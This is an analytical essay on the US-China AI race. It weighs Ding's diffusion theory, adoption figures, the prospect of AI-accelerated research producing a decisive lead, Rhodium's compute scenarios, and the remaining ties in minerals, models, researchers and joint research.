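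Ding's theory suggests, though he does not draw this inference himself, that a clean split might change the balance of power less than its supporters hope. If both sides had good enough models, the stronger side would be the one that put them to work in more firms. But the theory does not rule out two separate systems, since skill infrastructure is mostly national and China could spread Chinese models on Chinese chips. It therefore gives Washington a reason to question whether a split is worth pursuing, but only a weak reason to doubt that one will happen.

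The historical comparison is also imperfect, because a rival could copy a machine tool's design and then build as many as it liked, whereas AI needs chips every time somebody uses it, and China cannot yet make enough good ones. Export controls can therefore slow diffusion as well as invention. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that a shortage of chips was the most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap in adoption in the short term. David Feith, a former US official, told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that computing power was likely to decide the competition.

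Ding counts chip restrictions as one reason Chinese AI companies invest less than American ones, but he thinks weak demand may matter more, because Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for AI. If so, extra chips would not help much. But Chinese firms were short of computing power in 2026 even while H200 chips sat in Hong Kong, so supply now seems to be a constraint too.

Wei and Solingen see a related gap in Ding's theory, which focuses on institutions inside each country. They ask whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks. Farrell and Newman's chokepoints are bottlenecks of this kind. A country with excellent engineers would still struggle to spread AI if another government controlled the chips it runs on.

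### Which country is using AI more

In October 2026, Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, discussed why China may not be as far ahead in AI adoption as many people assume (Hoover Institution, *The US-China AI Race*, 2026). Some data suggest that China is behind. Microsoft estimates that 16.3% of people in China used a generative AI product in 2025 (The Wire China, 2026), compared with about 28% in the United States in the second half of that year.

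China's official internet agency, however, counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, more than a third of the population. The agency surveys people about what they use. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for each country's devices and internet access, which may work badly in China, where people mostly use Chinese apps. Neither method deals well with AI inside a shopping or messaging app, which people may use without choosing to or even noticing. The users of an open-weight model that a company has downloaded and adapted are also hard to count.

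Ding thinks surveys of businesses are worse. He told UBS that it is close to meaningless to find that 90% of firms in an industry "use AI", because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He would rather look at how many firms are hiring people with AI skills and how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) each industry pays for. The estimates by Microsoft and the Chinese agency are also limited as evidence for his theory because they count a student who asks a chatbot for homework help as a user, while productivity depends mostly on what firms do.

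China's government is trying to get firms to use more AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under the "AI Plus" policy for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. That October the Communist Party's Central Committee called for more use of AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance.

Ding said around the time his book came out that Chinese leaders had learned the wrong lesson from history and were pursuing leading sectors. AI Plus doesn't fit that description well. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard now call China's strategy "diffusion-forward", according to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia. The Chinese scholar Huang Ping thinks this suits China's strengths. In Farquharson's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang argues that the state should use its own purchasing to build a market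 for AI applications, since China is better at scaling up products than at inventing them. An opinion piece in Asia Times says the approach is already working and cites open models that anyone can adapt as evidence.

There is still little evidence of a benefit. Early in 2026 Alibaba and Tencent were giving away cash and bubble tea to attract users, which suggests weak demand, and in February the market regulator told internet companies to curb their promotions. AI Plus could help if the state becomes a reliable customer or pays for training. But a penetration target also rewards officials and firms for reporting AI use that does little for productivity. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed the book, raised this problem in general terms when he asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure.

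Ding expects the central government to do harm when it picks winning companies or technologies, and thinks provincial and local governments adapt better as AI changes. The success of AI Plus may depend on how much it leaves to them. The figures available so far fit an American lead in adoption better than a Chinese one, but they are too weak to show how large the lead is among businesses.

### Whether a lead could become decisive first

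Ding's argument assumes that a rival has time to adopt a technology that somebody else invented. His opponents think a rival may not have that time with AI. If AI can do AI research, the leading developer can use its best model to build a better one, and use that to build the next. A lead of a few months might then grow until the rival could not catch up, and give the leader military superiority before most firms had reorganised around AI.

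Ding answers that people in every generation tend to believe they live at a uniquely important time. This is a reason for caution, but some of the objection's predictions have begun to come true. The independent evaluator METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, a leading American developer, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate in detail.

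Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close to their American rivals. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

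How much a lead grows depends on whether the follower also speeds up. Suppose an American developer works at twice the old pace for a year, while a Chinese developer three months behind stays at the old pace. The lead grows to 15 months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace at the same time, the lead stays at three months of progress at the old pace, which the Chinese developer can now cover in a month and a half. The small gap in December suggests that Chinese developers have sped up too, whether through their own research or by learning from American models and methods. They may find it harder to keep this up with fewer chips, since AI research needs computing power for experiments.

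Even a country with a large lead in AI would have to turn that lead into power. Ding's argument still applies to economic growth, because a capable model that few firms use adds little to output. But a military or intelligence agency could gain from a new capability, such as a way into an enemy's computers, without waiting for the rest of the economy. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his analysis was about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. His theory is therefore weakest on military and intelligence uses, which worry advocates of export controls most.

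Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. An AI agent that can connect a factory's records to a model does some of the work of the ordinary engineers who, in Ding's theory, spread a technology through an economy. China's shortage of such engineers would then matter less, but its shortage of chips would matter more, because the agents need computing power.

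## The remaining ties in parts, models, people and research

Several analysts doubt a clean split between the American and Chinese AI industries because the two still exchange more than chips. "There's a lot of actual dependency," Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Washington Post, according to ChinaTechNews' *US wants to beat China in AI* (2026). Richard Gray and Michael Gary argue in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* that neither country can easily build a complete AI industry alone. Chinese companies use American capital markets and computing infrastructure, while American companies benefit from cheap Chinese models.

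Zheng Yongnian, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argues in an interview translated in Zhou (2026), *Why China-US Decoupling is Unworkable*, that complete decoupling is difficult even in high technology. He points out that direct trade between the two countries still exceeded $550 billion in 2025. But that total covers all goods, so it cannot show how hard it would be to separate the two countries in AI, and narrower measures are more useful for that.

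### Parts and materials

American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, according to a report from their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, published on 9 October 2026. The report's main finding is that companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan supply 95% of these purchases, but only 68% of the goods come from factories in those places (Liang and Wang, 2026, *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*). A chipmaker that checks only where its suppliers are headquartered will therefore miss much of its exposure.

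*New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) put China's share at more than 5% three days later, probably based on the same report. That would be at least $1.35 billion a year. The share is small, but a factory can stop because it lacks a material that costs almost nothing. Ruberry adds that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking.

Rare earths will be hard to replace. Some let magnets stay magnetic when hot, and these magnets have no commercial substitute in most of their uses, including data-centre hardware. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure, puts China's share of finished permanent magnets at nearly 90% and expects most mining and refining projects elsewhere to reach full scale only around 2035. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* adds that chipmakers must put materials from a new supplier through lengthy qualification.

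Buyers have started to look for alternatives to rare earths. TSMC has asked suppliers about motors without them for its factories' automation equipment, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths* (2026). TSMC has only surveyed suppliers, but if such motors work, it will need fewer rare earths long before the new mines open.

American data centres have reduced their direct purchases from China. ChinaTechNews reports that the largest operators imported about $45 billion of AI-related goods from China in 2025, including computer hardware, power equipment and cooling systems, down from about $55 billion in 2023. They were building far more in 2025, so China's share of their spending fell faster than the dollar value of these imports. Taiwan and Vietnam gained most of what China lost. But some goods from those places probably contain Chinese parts, so the operators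 may still depend on China for more than they buy from it directly.

Some suppliers depend on their customers just as heavily. Zhongji InnoLight, a Chinese company, makes optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light to carry data quickly between machines. Nearly 60% of its business comes from American customers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. In June 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless put InnoLight on its list of suppliers linked to the Chinese military.

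In robotics, replacing Chinese parts is possible but expensive. ChinaTechNews cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the parts for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus 2, cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $132,000 without them.

China still imports chipmaking equipment, and the amount reached a record in 2025, according to the American think tank Silverado (2026), which believes China is expanding its production of older types of chip. These purchases tie China to foreign suppliers, but they may also prepare it for a break, because its factories would keep their machines if deliveries stopped. The factories would still need spare parts and servicing.

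### Rhodium's scenarios for compute

China's other great need is compute. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate how American policy could change the gap between the total AI compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms.

In their first scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 chips. The result in 2030 also depends on how fast China increases its own chip production.

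| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, with supervised renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy has its largest effect if Chinese factories struggle. In that case, strict enforcement raises the lead in 2030 from 5 times to 17 times. If Chinese production grows fast, the choice of policy only moves the lead from 3 times to 5 times.

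The two AI systems could be more or less separate with the same American lead in compute. The United States could have five times China's compute in 2030 under either bargaining or strict enforcement. With bargaining, Chinese developers would still be renting compute from American companies, and Washington could order those companies to stop. Strict enforcement would separate the systems much more, because Chinese developers would be working mostly on Chinese chips.

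Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely. They expect that Washington won't commit fully to either policy, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence at the White House. Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance. If they are right, some compute will keep crossing the border for years, but Chinese developers will have good reason not to count on it.

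These ratios depend on what the analyst includes. ChinaTechNews cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American companies already have ten times as much processing power as Chinese ones for developing, testing and running models. That is well above Rhodium's figures for a scenario without strict enforcement.

### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open-weight models are now common in American business. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS. ChinaTechNews reports that DoorDash also uses Chinese models and that other American companies have adopted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

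One measure of their spread is the number of derivatives, new models that other developers make by adapting an existing one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, by March 2026. No other model family had as many. The count covers developers everywhere, including hobbyists who may never have used what they made, so it measures Qwen's popularity better than American companies' dependence on it.

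The main attraction of Chinese models is their price. Luong found that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. Companies depend on Chinese models much less than chipmakers depend on rare earths, because a company that lost access to new Chinese models could switch to American ones. It might pay several times as much, though, and would have to repeat any customisation.

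The Trump administration was weighing limits on Chinese models in July 2026, and nearly 300 American companies opposed them. American security agencies have accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of training their systems on American models without permission.

If that accusation is right, Chinese developers depend on American models too. They have certainly used open ones, as when DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama. The more their progress depends on the outputs of closed American models, the more they would lose if American developers managed to block their access.

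### Researchers who stay and researchers who never come

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China, a rough sign of origin, and were working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

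That is close to the historical norm. Nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*. Seven years of political tension seem to have driven away few established researchers. But a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten who left for China, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot.

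The United States has done worse at attracting new people. American institutions employed 59% of the researchers in the 2019 sample, and 27% of those employees had graduated in China. When the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, repeated the analysis using NeurIPS 2022 authors, the American share had fallen to 42%. By then, 38% of the top researchers at American organisations had Chinese degrees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

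Chinese graduates at American institutions made up about 16% of the whole sample in both years (59% × 27%, then 42% × 38%), while the share of all Chinese graduates rose from 29% to nearly half. The proportion of these graduates working at American institutions therefore fell from more than half to about a third, even as those institutions came to rely more on Chinese talent.

In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked for career records of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found them for 271. Of these, 145 had never worked or studied outside China. Another 80 had spent time at an American institution, and most of those 80 were now in China.

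Johnston and Zegart started with people who wrote a Chinese company's papers, so they were bound to find many returnees. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already in the United States, so they could not count those who never came. Together the two studies suggest that most Chinese researchers who settle in America stay, but that China can now train a leading team largely by itself.

More recent evidence on arrivals is thinner. A computer scientist at a leading American public university said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, two of China's best universities. Sheehan and Zhuang note that at the end of 2025, daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic number.

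### Joint papers

Will Knight of WIRED magazine used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding tool, to analyse the 5,290 papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. He found 141 with authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but their share fell from 2.98% to 2.67% because the total number of papers grew faster. If the share had held steady, there would have been about 158 joint papers. With counts this small, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

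*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers almost 500,000 papers published between 1990 and 2021. American researchers wrote a growing share of their papers with Chinese colleagues, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors slipped after 2017. Both shares count the same joint papers, so they diverged because China's total output was growing faster than America's. By 2025 China produced 35.9% of the world's AI publications, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025).

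China's growth may not explain everything. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and told The Wire China that the US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. She also sees research networks forming two clusters, one around each country. Yet *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the two countries still form the largest pairing in international AI research, with about 12.4% of the collaboration.

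A break would probably isolate Chinese researchers more than American ones. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that in 2017–2021 the United States had significant research links with 46 countries, while China had them with 17, mostly neighbours and allies.

Conferences are hubs in this network, and a brief threat to exclude some Chinese institutions from one of them led an important Chinese body to look for alternatives. In March 2026 NeurIPS, run by a foundation in San Diego, announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. It reversed the decision four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. Even after NeurIPS apologised, the association refused to count the conference's 2026 papers when assessing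 scientists, and it asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how they could become more competitive.

### Which ties could survive a break

These ties may not last. Governments can stop some of them by order, and what remains would depend on which tie they stopped.

| Tie | What a government could stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and parts | New shipments | Stockpiles and installed equipment |
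| Rented compute | Access to the chips | Models already trained on them |
| Open-weight models | New releases and lawful business use | Copies already downloaded |
| Researchers | Visas and travel | People already settled abroad |
| Joint research | Shared projects, funding and conferences | Published papers |

The items in the last column would do little to prevent a clean split. An American company that runs a copy of Qwen on its own servers needs nothing more from Alibaba, and a Chinese engineer can use an old American paper without speaking to its authors. A Chinese-born researcher who has settled in California is part of the American system whether or not anyone new arrives. Downloaded models also age quickly, so companies would replace them as better ones came out.

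The ties that make one country depend on the other are mostly easy to cut. CSIS gives another example, the 286 Chinese companies listed on American exchanges. Washington could expel them, but Chinese companies could raise at least some of the money they now raise there closer to home. In Hong Kong alone, 114 new listings raised $37 billion in 2025.

A government may keep a tie it could cut if cutting it would do too much damage to its own interests. This is the best reason to think today's ties will continue, and it is why Rhodium expects Washington to hesitate. But cutting ties becomes less damaging as each side finds substitutes. American data centre operators already buy less from China, and Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers at home.

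On current estimates, China may reduce its most serious dependence before the United States does. If China's chip production grows fast, its firms could have compute equal to a fifth of America's by 2030 even under strict enforcement, whereas most new sources of rare earths will not reach full scale until around 2035. China would still be well behind in compute, and its factories would still need foreign machines or good Chinese replacements. The United States could shorten its wait by stockpiling rare earths or using motors that need none.
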